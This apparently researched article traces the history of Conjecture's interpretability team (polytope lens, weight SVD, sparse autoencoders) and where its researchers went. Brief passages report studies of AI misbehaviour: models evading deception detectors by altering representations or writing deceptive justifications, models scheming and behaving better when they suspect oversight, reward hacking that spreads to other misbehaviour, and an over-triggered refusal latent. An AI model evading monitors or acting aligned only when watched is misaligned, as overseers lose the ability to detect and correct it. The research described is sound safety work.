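# What became of Conjecture's interpretability team: the researchers, sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition

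## What did Conjecture's interpretability team work on, and why did it break up?

Conjecture is a London company that works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it as a for-profit startup. Leahy and Black had helped start EleutherAI, an online research collective that trained large language models and released them for anyone to use. Alfour had run a firm of cryptocurrency engineers. According to *Conjecture* (Leahy, Black and colleagues, 2022), a review of its first eight months, the company began in March 2022 with three founders and five employees.

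Some of Conjecture's researchers worked on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Their main paper, on what they called the polytope lens, lists Black and Lee Sharkey as joint first authors. The other nine authors are Dan Braun, Beren Millidge, Eric Winsor, Leo Grinsztajn, Jacob Merizian, Carlos Ramón Guevara, Kip Parker and the two remaining founders, Leahy and Alfour. The core team was probably smaller than that list. The CV of Millidge, a neuroscientist by training, lists a term as head of research from September 2022 to May 2023 and a team of four full-time researchers and two interns. In December 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge also wrote a short report on sparse autoencoders, a way of splitting a network's internal signals into readable parts.

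### Neurons, features and superposition

In training, a neural network learns a large set of numbers, its parameters or weights, which stay fixed while it runs. For each input, it computes other numbers, called activations, layer by layer. A neuron is one position in a layer. It takes a weighted sum of activations from the previous layer and applies a simple nonlinear function, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a wheel in a photograph.

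A single neuron in a neural network often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret the network one neuron at a time. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both dog noses and metal poles. A neuron in the language model GPT-2 Medium responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions.

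One explanation is superposition. A layer of 1,000 neurons can have at most 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. To represent more features than that, the network must use overlapping directions, and each neuron ends up responding to several features. Black and colleagues illustrate how a network can still detect a particular feature. Suppose neuron A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and neuron B to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. If each outputs 1 when it responds, a later "car" neuron can add the two outputs, subtract 1.5 and apply a ReLU. A wheel gives 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the car neuron fires. A cat ear alone gives −0.5, which the ReLU turns into zero. A picture with both a cat ear and a dog nose would make the car neuron fire by mistake, so the arrangement works well only if features rarely occur together.

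### The polytope lens

By 2022 many researchers had switched from single neurons to directions, or weighted combinations of neurons, as the unit of explanation. On this view, the direction of an activation vector represents its meaning and the length represents its strength. Black and colleagues objected that this leaves out the network's nonlinearities. If length represented only strength, stretching the vector would not change its meaning. But when they stretched InceptionV1's hidden activations for a photograph of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah. A direction therefore keeps its meaning only within some range of lengths, which the theory of directions did not specify.

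Their proposal starts from the fact that ReLU networks are piecewise linear. A layer with input activations x, weights W and constant terms b computes ReLU(Wx + b). This equals D(Wx + b), where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. While no neuron switches, D stays the same and the layer is a linear map plus a constant. Each neuron switches along a flat boundary, and together these boundaries divide the space of activations into convex regions, or polytopes. Two neurons whose boundaries cross make four polytopes. Later layers add more boundaries, which bend where they meet earlier ones, but inside any one polytope the whole stack of layers is still equivalent to one linear map plus a constant.

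The number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so the paper identifies each one by a spline code, a string of ones and zeros that records which neurons are on. The codes of neighbouring polytopes differ in one digit, so these polytopes transform their contents in nearly the same way. Black and colleagues suggested that a feature might be a group of neighbouring polytopes and drew three predictions from this.

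They expected a polysemantic direction to pass through several regions, each with one meaning. To look for such regions, they grouped activations from InceptionV1 and GPT-2 with a standard clustering algorithm. Most of the clusters made sense, with themes such as a kind of animal, strings of DNA letters or an emotional state. Clustering the spline codes also worked. These results support the team's view less than they seem to, because any small enough neighbourhood of activations should hold similar inputs, as the paper points out. When the team used a conventional method to extract 64 directions from one layer of GPT-2 Small, most of those directions also had a single meaning, as one would expect if the rival view were right.

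If boundaries separate meanings, a straight line between images of different classes should cross more of them per unit of distance than a line between images of the same class. The next, more telling test confirmed this in the trained InceptionV1. The difference was small but highly statistically significant. It was larger in layers nearer the output and absent from an untrained network.

The last prediction was that when stretching or shrinking a vector changes the network's answer, the change happens where boundaries are dense. This held only for shrinking, where the team found a dense shell of boundaries about halfway between the original vector and zero. When they stretched the vector, the answer often changed even though the vector crossed few boundaries. Polytopes could therefore be used to predict how far a vector can shrink before its direction loses its meaning, but not how far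 it can stretch, as in the example where the network's answer changed from cougar to cheetah.

Black and colleagues wrote that they were "not sure" whether polytopes were worth the trouble. Directions can be combined, so an explanation can treat "red" and "wheel" separately, but an activation belongs to only one cluster at a time, which amounts to a dictionary of features with only one entry in use. They noted that a better description would let several entries be active together, and the December report on sparse autoencoders took up that idea.

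In the forum discussion of *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, one commenter objected that every ReLU network manipulates polytopes, even one with random weights, so we can't conclude from the mathematics alone that polytopes are the right unit for understanding. The commenter added that the case for directions never required a network to be linear throughout, because nonlinear steps can turn one set of meaningful directions into another. Sharkey replied to a different reader that meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes can coexist. If every boundary ran through the origin, the polytopes would be open-ended cones and would in effect be directions.

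### Reading the weights directly

Millidge and Black tried something quite different later in 2022. They looked at the weights of GPT-2 and ran no inputs through the model at all. Their tool was the singular value decomposition, a standard piece of linear algebra that writes any matrix M as a sum of simple parts:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how far an input vector points along v, multiplies that by the number σ, and outputs the result along u. The parts are ordered by size, and the v directions are at right angles to one another, as are the u directions.

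A transformer, the type of network behind language models, keeps a running vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and every layer reads from that vector and adds to it. A final matrix then turns the vector into a score for each of about 50,000 possible next tokens. Millidge and Black decomposed a weight matrix, took the singular vectors in the same space as the running vector, multiplied each by the final matrix, and listed the tokens with the highest scores. In one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) near the end of GPT-2 Medium, the top tokens for one singular vector were words about writing. Others gave words about recordings and journals, and another gave words about social media. The singular vectors of random matrices showed no such themes.

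They first checked the impression by labelling 960 directions by hand, which took about six hours. They counted a direction as readable if roughly 70 to 80 per cent of its top tokens fitted a theme. They then had GPT-3 label the top 30 directions in each feed-forward layer of three sizes of GPT-2, with a second prompt to catch invented themes. By this method, 70 to 80 per cent of the directions were readable overall, with a lower share in early layers and a higher share in late ones. In the hand labelling, smaller directions were harder to read, but GPT-3's labels showed no such decline. GPT-3 tended to report themes everywhere, so the automatic figure is probably too high.

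A list of words shows only what a direction resembles, so Millidge and Black tested what the network does with a direction by subtracting a single σuvᵀ from the weights. Removing a "fire" direction made the word "fire" much less likely after a prompt that called for it, and removing other directions from the same head had less effect. But removing one direction rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, because the processing was spread over many layers.

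The method has limits that more labelling would not fix. A matrix has no more singular directions than its smaller dimension, and they must be at right angles. If the network keeps more features than that in overlapping directions, as superposition implies, the decomposition must miss or blend some of them. When two singular values are nearly equal, a little noise will rotate their directions almost arbitrarily within the plane they span. The method also worked poorly on the matrices that determine which tokens an attention head attends to. Because it uses only the weights, it can show what a network could do but not what the network does with a given sentence.

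Other people were still interested. Davis Brown, who had applied the same decomposition to image classifiers, reported a matching pattern, including a largest direction that was less readable than the rest. TransformerLens, an open-source interpretability toolkit, includes the procedure, and its *transformer_lens.SVDInterpreter* documentation warns that numerical instability makes results differ between machines. Singular directions are still in use. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits attention heads and feed-forward layers along them, and *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) offers them as a training-free alternative to sparse autoencoders.

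### The turn to cognitive emulation

Conjecture's founders criticized the polytope work more harshly than most outsiders did. In November 2022 Leahy and colleagues called its current practical utility "negligible" and regretted the months spent polishing it. They had moved the researchers to much shorter projects, and thought the interpretability team had learned more in the last two months than in the first six. They also said money was tight, so the company would build products to sell and concentrate on one unifying agenda, which still included interpretability.

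Three months later, Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), dated 25 February, named the agenda and announced it as a "new primary safety proposal and research direction". Cognitive emulation means building AI systems that imitate human reasoning, so that people can tell in advance what the systems can and cannot do. The company withheld most of the technical detail because, it said, other developers were racing towards ever more powerful AI.

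Meanwhile, Leahy, the chief executive, had turned against interpretability, at least as a route to safety. In a talk at MIT in March 2023, summarised that August in *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety* (Leahy, 2023), he argued that interpretability would by default probably be "net dangerous". Most of it, he said, would help developers make AI more capable without helping anyone oversee it. He also argued that an advanced AI would do much of its thinking through its surroundings, where researchers studying its internals would miss it.

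Millidge left in May. The link between the new agenda and the departures comes from *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023), which two anonymous writers, one of them a technical AI safety researcher, published on 12 June. It reports that "many researchers working on mechanistic interpretability left the team after Conjecture's pivot", and names Sharkey among them. This claims only that the departures followed the pivot, which fits the dates. Researchers whose chief executive publicly doubts their field have an obvious reason to leave, but the critics quoted no one who had left. Millidge's CV gives no reason for leaving, and Leahy's post does not mention the departures. Conjecture's leaders replied to the critique at length, calling it a "hit piece" and complaining of inaccuracies and outdated material, but they neither confirmed nor disputed this point. Shortage of money, the wish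 for a single agenda and disagreement over interpretability may all have contributed.

The same critique contains the harshest contemporary judgement of the research. The critics thought that Conjecture's public output, taken together, would at best reach the standard of a workshop paper. They found the polytope work exploratory, with unclear hypotheses and little evidence, and preferred two interpretability papers from Redwood Research, a non-profit with similar funding. The complaint about evidence is fair for the clustering experiments but less so for the comparison of boundary densities, which tested a stated prediction against an untrained control. Conjecture conceded in its reply that its research output had been weak.

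Other responses were more favorable. In a comment on the founders' review, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, agreed that the company had not addressed the hard core of alignment but strongly supported its plan to publish short, unpolished experiments. A commenter on the critique, whom the critics called Marius, argued that it was unfair to judge such posts by the standards of conference papers, which they were never meant to be. Marius added that the work on singular values and on sparse coding, the idea behind sparse autoencoders, had led several independent researchers to change the direction of their research. The critics replied that they had not known this and that it raised their opinion of the work.

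## Where did the researchers go?

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge later helped start Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for deception. Apollo was publicly announced on 30 May 2023, according to Sharkey's list of forum posts. Millidge left Conjecture that same month, and the company had turned to cognitive emulation three months earlier. Sharkey co-founded Apollo and became its chief strategy officer, with Marius Hobbhahn as chief executive. In *About me*, Braun reports moving from Conjecture to Apollo as a founding member and lead engineer.

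### Why Apollo had two arms

Apollo Research's founding announcement focuses on the danger that a model will appear to share its developers' aims when it does not, and hide this from the people overseeing it. Apollo planned to audit leading AI companies' models from outside and to advise governments. The founders did not think this would solve alignment. They hoped good tests for deception would let developers notice a failure and try again, when they might otherwise get no second chance after the first serious one.

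One arm of the organisation would test behaviour by breaking deception down into the abilities a model needs for it, such as awareness of its own situation, and measuring each one. The other arm would do interpretability. The founders wanted both because they expected sufficiently capable models to fool every behavioural test, so that only examining a model's internals could reveal the problem. In 2023 they did not think interpretability was ready for the strongest models, so they kept the two kinds of work separate at first and planned to combine them later. Apollo Research gave a milder version of the reason in an August 2023 hiring notice, which said that internal and behavioural evidence together give stronger assurance than behavioural evidence alone.

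Apollo's interpretability team continued an existing approach to superposition, probably the sparse autoencoders that the three had already tried at Conjecture, and began a new one. Apollo kept the new approach private, citing "potential infohazard concerns" in the hiring notice. An infohazard is true information that could do harm if it spread. Apollo was presumably concerned about the harm Leahy had warned about, a boost to AI capabilities. Its founders accepted that interpretability might one day carry this risk, but unlike Leahy, they considered current research strongly positive for safety.

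Braun ran the interpretability work with Lucius Bushnaq, who did not co-write the polytope paper, and Sharkey advised them. Despite the secrecy, Sharkey's name appeared on eight interpretability posts and papers between February and August 2024, most of them on sparse autoencoders and related methods.

### Zyphra and the UK AI Security Institute

Millidge had left by then. According to his CV, he was one of Apollo's four co-founders from May to July 2023, and helped with fundraising, organisation, direction and the first hires. He left to start Zyphra, an AI company in Palo Alto, where he is chief scientist. On his personal website, Beren, he calls Zyphra "an open superintelligence company" and says he leads its technical teams.

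Millidge's 2024 publications included Zamba, a compact language model with 7 billion parameters, Zyda, a dataset of 1.3 trillion tokens for training open language models, and a method for processing long texts on clusters of graphics chips. The publication list on his CV runs to 2024, and its only interpretability items are the three Conjecture reports from 2022. Of the people who can be traced, he has moved furthest from interpretability, having turned to building models.

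Black, the Conjecture co-founder, joined the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, describes him in its profile *Sid Black* as a research scientist who builds autonomy evaluations, which test how far AI agents can act independently and what harm they could do. The profile uses the institute's name from before February 2025, the AI Safety Institute, so he had probably joined by then.

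By March 2026 Black was on the institute's Model Transparency team. According to the MATS page *Joseph Bloom*, Bloom heads that team and works on the risk of losing control of AI, ways to keep models monitorable, and interpretability. He used to maintain TransformerLens, the toolkit that includes Conjecture's singular value procedure. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) follows up an Anthropic study of models that learn to cheat on their training tasks and then misbehave in other ways.

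Black also contributed to the institute's interpretability software. *vLLM-Lens* introduces a tool that reads or changes a model's activations while the model runs. On a single GPU, it was 8 to 44 times faster than the alternatives its developers tested, though they noted that a planned version of one rival would close the gap. In *vLLM plugin for interacting with activations during inference*, Cooney credits Black with the original idea for how the tool attaches to the program that runs the model.

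In one test, the developers used the tool to apply three lie-detection probes to 371 samples. These probes are simple classifiers that look for signs of lying in a model's activations. The test took under four and a half minutes with Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters. GPT-2 Medium, one of the models in the polytope paper, has about 350 million. Black has returned to interpretability, but to a different kind. The tool is meant for finding or altering information in very large models without fully understanding how they process it, whereas the polytope work was an attempt to identify the basic units of that processing.

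At least one other author of the polytope paper, Jacob Merizian, works at the same institute. MATS's profile *Jacob Merizian* describes him as a research scientist who leads one of its workstreams and previously did interpretability research. MATS also profiles an Eric Winsor, very probably the polytope author, who tests the safeguards of leading models at the institute. Léo Grinsztajn seems to have left AI safety. WeAreDevelopers' *Leo Grinsztajn* is about a researcher of that name at Prior Labs, which builds models for tables of business data and which the software group SAP recently bought.

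### The second dispersal

Apollo was still committed to interpretability at the end of 2024, although its behavioural tests had become much better known. They had shown that several leading models were capable of scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that their developers do not share. Apollo had also tested OpenAI's o1 before its release, and the press around the world reported the findings. In its *18-month update* (December 2024), Apollo Research introduces itself as "an evaluation organization".

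The interpretability team had spent the previous six months on a method for splitting up a network's parameters, which it had so far applied only to toy models. It had also trained probes to detect deception. The resulting paper, *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, appeared at ICML 2025, according to ML Anthology's *Heimersheim, Stefan*. Early results suggested that the probes could be one safeguard among several but were not reliable enough on their own.

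Apollo also had a larger ambition for the team. In its December update, it complained that most interpretability research followed the directions the frontier AI companies were pursuing. It saw many problems in current methods, "some of which we helped develop". It called for an organisation outside those companies that would improve the methods and try to find their faults, and said it would like to become that organisation.

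Apollo had grounds for the ambition, because a large philanthropic donor had commissioned it to design a programme of support for the field. As part of this, Sharkey was working with many prominent researchers on a review of the field's open problems, and it came out in January 2025. But the plan depended on a funder, and Apollo had about nine months of funding left. It was looking for donors who would commit seven-figure sums year after year. Its leaders spent much of their time on fundraising, and they wanted more money partly to pay "less uncompetitive salaries".

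Within six months, the people who had led the work had left Apollo. On 3 June 2025, in episode *41* of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) introduced Sharkey as a researcher at Goodfire, an American interpretability company, who had "recently left" Apollo. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), published the same month, lists all three as Goodfire employees. According to a footnote, Bushnaq and Braun had done most of the work while still at Apollo. They released the code under Goodfire's name, so the project moved with them. Apollo's website had carried the team's previous paper on the subject in late January, so the moves probably happened between February and early June.

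Stefan Heimersheim had worked at Apollo on both parameter decomposition and deception probes. According to his staff page at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, he worked there until February 2026 and is now at Google DeepMind, one of the companies to which Apollo had wanted a counterweight. At FAR.AI he continued the work on probes and helped study what happens when developers train a model against a deception detector. Some models changed their internal representations to evade the detector, and others wrote deceptive text with justifications that got past it. Combining a penalty from the detector with a strong enough restraint on how far training moved the model from its starting point could suppress both kinds of evasion.

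Nobody involved seems to have explained the moves publicly. Sharkey writes only "Goodfire (London). Formerly cofounded Apollo Research" on his forum profile. Hobbhahn's *The case for AGI safety products* (January 2026) names Goodfire as the company building interpretability tools and Apollo as one building tools to monitor AI agents, but does not mention that some of Apollo's researchers had moved to Goodfire.

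The circumstances suggest some motives. Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in June 2024, according to Contrary Research. The company worked only on interpretability, and it had money. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A* appeared on 17 April 2025, in the months when the Apollo researchers were moving, and its *Our Series B* announced another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion in February 2026. The company also backed the kind of research the newcomers wanted to do. Goodfire's *Stanford Guest Lectures* lists parameter decomposition among its fundamental research directions. Nor did they have to leave London, where MATS's *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq* lists the two as mentoring junior researchers together.

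The move partly achieved what Apollo had hoped for, a well-funded interpretability group outside the frontier AI companies. But Apollo had in mind a philanthropic institute, which could have devoted itself to testing the field's methods. Goodfire is funded by venture capital and has to find customers. Its partners include the Mayo Clinic, Microsoft and the Arc Institute, a biomedical research centre.

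### Apollo in late 2026

Apollo has since taken investors' money as well. On 20 January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that can make a profit but has a public mission written into its charter. It said demand for its work was growing faster than a non-profit could meet. The venture firm 50Y led the first investment round, and Juniper Ventures, which also invested in Goodfire, took part. To protect the mission, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a director independent of both the company and its funders, with a second such seat if the board grows to six.

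When the founders announced Apollo in 2023, they were already considering a for-profit form and named auditing and interpretability tools as things they might sell, though they worried about the incentives. By 2026 the product was instead Watcher, which monitors AI agents that write code and blocks or redirects them when they do something they should not, such as leaking passwords. Hobbhahn argued that customers' everyday problems with such agents overlap with the dangers of more advanced AI, so a company can learn about those dangers by solving the everyday problems. He conceded that the search for profit can also pull a company "sideways", away from the core problem.

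Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes teams for scheming research, monitoring and governance, but none for interpretability. Apollo still runs the behavioural tests it became known for, and Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn* lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 among the models whose published safety reports include them. But its priority is now what it calls the science of scheming. Its researchers are studying whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default, and whether training against such preferences will fail. They suspect that longer and more demanding training tasks make the problem worse, and are testing this. The governance team studies how governments should prepare for a loss of control over AI. Apollo has also opened an office in San Francisco and planned another in Washington.

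The worry that led the founders to set up an interpretability arm has become more pressing. Apollo's researchers have found that models in frontier training can start to reason at length about whether anyone is overseeing them, and that they appear better aligned when they do. In autumn 2026 Hobbhahn told the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse. Around the same time, Apollo Research called for embedded evaluators, outside testers with the same access as a developer's employees during a model's development. It argued that testing only the finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, because they arose much earlier.

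## How did sparse autoencoders become a standard method, and what was Conjecture's part?

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations by adding together a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary. The clusters in the polytope paper could not be combined in this way.

To train one, researchers run text through a model and record its activations at one point, often for billions of tokens. For each recorded vector x, the autoencoder first computes

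h = ReLU(Wx + b)

Each number in h is the strength of one latent, as researchers call the entries of the dictionary. The autoencoder then rebuilds the vector as

x′ = Dh

where each column of D is one latent's direction. There are usually more latents than x has dimensions. Training adjusts W, b and D to reduce

loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on latent activations, weighted by λ. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the penalty falls only if latents activate more weakly or not at all. The columns of D have a fixed length of 1 because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by making h tiny and D huge.

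For example, a layer might have two neurons and three features, whose directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866), at 120 degrees to one another. When only the second feature is present, at strength 1, the activation is (−0.5, 0.866). Describing it neuron by neuron takes two numbers whose sizes add up to 1.37, while the feature directions need only a single 1, so the penalty favours the true directions. The encoder can easily find this description. If the rows of W are the three directions and b is zero, Wx is (−0.5, 1, −0.5), and the ReLU turns this into (0, 1, 0).

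If the first two features are both present at strength 1, the same encoder outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0), which picks out the right features but at half their strength. Like superposition, the method works well only when few features are active together.

### The report of December 2022

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so nobody can check directly whether an autoencoder has found them. For Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge therefore made artificial activations from features they had chosen. They drew twice as many random directions as there were dimensions and built each data vector by adding a few of them at random strengths. To make the data more realistic, they made some features occur more often than others and some tend to occur together.

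They then compared the learned directions with the true ones by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. For each true feature, they took the highest similarity with any learned direction, and they averaged these values over all the features. An average of 1 would mean that the autoencoder had found every feature exactly, though it could also have learned extra directions, which do not lower the score.

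The autoencoder recovered the features almost completely for values of λ from about 0.03 to 0.3 and for dictionaries between one and eight times the true size. This surprised the team a little, because an autoencoder might have rebuilt the data well from the wrong directions, as happened when λ was too low. Mathematicians had already proved that a penalty of this kind can recover the true features, but the report showed that a very simple network was enough.

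The results on a real language model were weak. The team trained autoencoders on its own six-layer model and looked for the signs that had indicated success on the artificial data. One sign was agreement between dictionaries of different sizes, since there is only one correct set of features but many incorrect ones. On the real model, the dictionaries often disagreed. Another sign was latents that never activate, which had shown that a dictionary was large enough. None appeared, even in the largest dictionaries. The team concluded, very tentatively, that a model with a running vector of 256 numbers might hold over 100,000 features. At that rate, extracting a large model's features could cost more than training the model.

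In a later review of the report, Sharkey, evidently the reviewer, regretted publishing that figure because readers took it too seriously. The autoencoders had probably not trained for long enough. In April 2023 the team published a small update on a tiny language model, with a running vector of 16 numbers and 64 neurons in the layer under study. These results looked much more like those from the artificial data. The team estimated that the layer held between 512 and 1,024 features, about 600 of them easy to label. One latent responded to the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr". The update showed that the method could work on a real language model, but the model was far too small to settle how much compute the method would need.

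Conjecture's code was proprietary, so outsiders had to rebuild the experiment. *[Replication] Conjecture’s Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, from June 2023, repeats the work on artificial data with public code. It mentions two more replications, one by Adam Shai and one by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic.

### From small models to GPT-4

Two papers in the autumn of 2023 made the method widely known. One, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), applied it to two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Sharkey, by then at Apollo, supervised the project and co-wrote the paper. To measure how interpretable the latents were, the group had a language model describe each one from examples and then use the description to predict its activity on new text. The latents scored much better than single neurons, random directions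 and the directions from two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and nearly disappeared in the last one.

The group also tested whether the model uses these directions. They gave it prompts such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" and tried to change its answer from Bob to Vanessa by editing activations. Editing along the latents took fewer changes than editing along directions found by principal component analysis, a statistical method. In another test, removing a latent that responded to apostrophes mainly made the model less likely to predict "s" as the next token.

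Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic studied a smaller model in far more depth in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They then repeated the procedure on a second model that differed only in its random starting point. The median correlation between a latent and its closest counterpart in the second model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Neel Nanda trained an autoencoder on another one-layer model and reported that the core results seemed to hold.

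Anthropic had first hoped to build models without superposition, an alternative that Conjecture's researchers had also described as increasingly attractive in their report. Bricken and colleagues use an example to explain why they gave up on this. In the example, four features never occur together, each calls for a different next word, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the model predicts that feature's word correctly and otherwise guesses among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to the first two features, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that responds to two features, even when the model has no overlapping directions. That left them with dictionary learning, the general name for methods that learn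 a list of directions.

It also left open whether the method could scale to large models. Bricken and colleagues calculated that an autoencoder for one layer of 10,000 neurons could need 20 billion parameters, but they thought leading AI companies were well placed to solve such an engineering problem. Two companies tried within a year. In May 2024, Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* described dictionaries of up to 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its main commercial models. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers forced it to a high value, the model described itself as the bridge. In June, OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reported a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. OpenAI had dropped the penalty on h and instead kept a fixed number of the strongest latents for each input.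 The penalty was known to make the autoencoder underestimate the strength of every latent. With one latent, λ = 1 and a true value of 2, for example, the loss is lowest at 1.5.

Google DeepMind then released Gemma Scope, a free collection of autoencoders for every layer of two of its open Gemma 2 models and some layers of a third. People with limited computing budgets could now study latents without training their own autoencoders.

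### Who deserves the credit

Sparse autoencoders predate Conjecture's work. Neuroscientists had worked on sparse coding since the 1990s, and others had used sparse autoencoders on word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words. In 2021 Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to a 12-layer transformer. But according to Bricken and colleagues, that dictionary had fewer directions than the activation space had dimensions, so it could not have separated all the features of a network in superposition.

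Anthropic also had the idea before Conjecture's report. Its *Toy Models of Superposition* (September 2022) listed dictionary learning among three possible remedies for superposition, and Sharkey, Braun and Millidge wrote their report in response. But Anthropic was trying several approaches at once, and its researchers write in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the Conjecture authors "deserve credit for focusing on dictionary learning and especially the sparse autoencoder approach". One of those researchers, Bricken, had commented on the report before its publication. Their summary of the report mistakenly gives Conjecture's language model one layer instead of six.

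Cunningham and colleagues say that they build on Conjecture's report, while Bricken and colleagues describe their work as parallel to it. In a later review of the report, Sharkey guessed that it had brought progress forward by "somewhere between 0.1 to 4 counterfactual months". That seems about right for a company already working on the idea, but the effect was probably larger on independent researchers, who could start from a simple recipe and advice on its settings. Sharkey saw the report's effect as partial support for Conjecture's policy of publishing quick, rough results, which critics had attacked.

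### Doubts about the latents

Bricken and colleagues had noticed that a larger dictionary can split a feature into several narrower ones, as well as add missing features. They called this feature splitting. With 512 latents, one responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as text. With 4,096 there were three: one each for letters, digits, and strings that encode readable text. With 16,384 there were many more. This did not alarm them, since the real features may lie in tight groups, each of which a small dictionary summarises. But they also found hundreds of latents for the word "the", such as "the" in physics and "the" in mathematics. The penalty on h may have pushed the autoencoder towards such narrow latents. Sharkey took this more pessimistic view in his review of the report, arguing that the latents are probably too fine-grained and may not match the distinctions the network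 relies on.

Feature absorption is a related but more troublesome problem than splitting. Suppose a model has one feature for "begins with S" and another for the word "short", at right angles to each other. On "short", both are present at strength 1, so two separate latents would incur a sparsity penalty of 2. A single latent pointing along their sum rebuilds the same vector at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. Training favours the lower penalty, so the latent for "begins with S" doesn't activate on "short". A researcher who relied on that latent would wrongly conclude that the model had missed the first letter. David Chanin, Joseph Bloom and colleagues described the problem in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and found that changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not fix it.

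One proposed remedy is Matryoshka training, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones and trains each small one to reconstruct the activations on its own, so that the general latents can't rely on the specific ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page says this helps autoencoders find more useful concepts and resolves flaws in them.

Even a readable dictionary may leave out much of what a model computes. Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when the rebuilt activations replace the originals at just one layer of a language model, the model usually predicts text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. OpenAI reported about a tenth for its GPT-4 autoencoder. Leo Gao, the lead author of OpenAI's paper, mostly agreed with Bushnaq but also wanted to judge autoencoders by how well people can explain their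 latents. Nanda replied that the drop in performance is hard to convert accurately into computing power, but guessed that autoencoders could still be useful.

Readability also turned out to be weak evidence. In January 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on untrained transformers, whose weights were random. Automated scoring of the kind Cunningham's group had used rated the resulting latents about as readable as those from trained models. This is probably because even a random network's activations carry information about which word it received, and a latent that responds to a single word is easy to describe. The finding casts doubt on the scores more than on autoencoders. It doesn't undermine Cunningham's comparison between methods, which were all applied to the same trained model, or the experiments that changed the model's output.

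### Are they useful?

Poor results on practical tasks did the most to reduce enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni, Josh Engels and colleagues trained probes on more than 100 datasets, including under conditions where a good sparse autoencoder ought to help, such as scarce data and wrong labels. Probes that used sparse autoencoder latents had no consistent advantage over the best ordinary methods. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary probes on raw activations detected harmful requests better than probes that used sparse autoencoders, especially on kinds of prompt missing from the training data. The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

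Defenders answered that these tests measure the wrong thing. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that a dictionary is valuable for finding concepts nobody thought to look for, since a researcher who already knows the concept can train a probe for it. The base64 latents are a good example, because nobody at Anthropic had set out to find a latent for encoded text.

Anthropic has also used latents to trace the cause of odd behaviour. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 questions with two possible answers each. It got all of them right, but accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent when they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm. Using a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers, they traced much of the effect to a single latent for refusal, which kept the model from attending to the correct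 answer. Pushing against that latent brought accuracy back to 93 per cent. Refusal was a fairly obvious explanation, so this is better evidence that latents can explain a behaviour than that they reveal unexpected concepts.

### The method in late 2026

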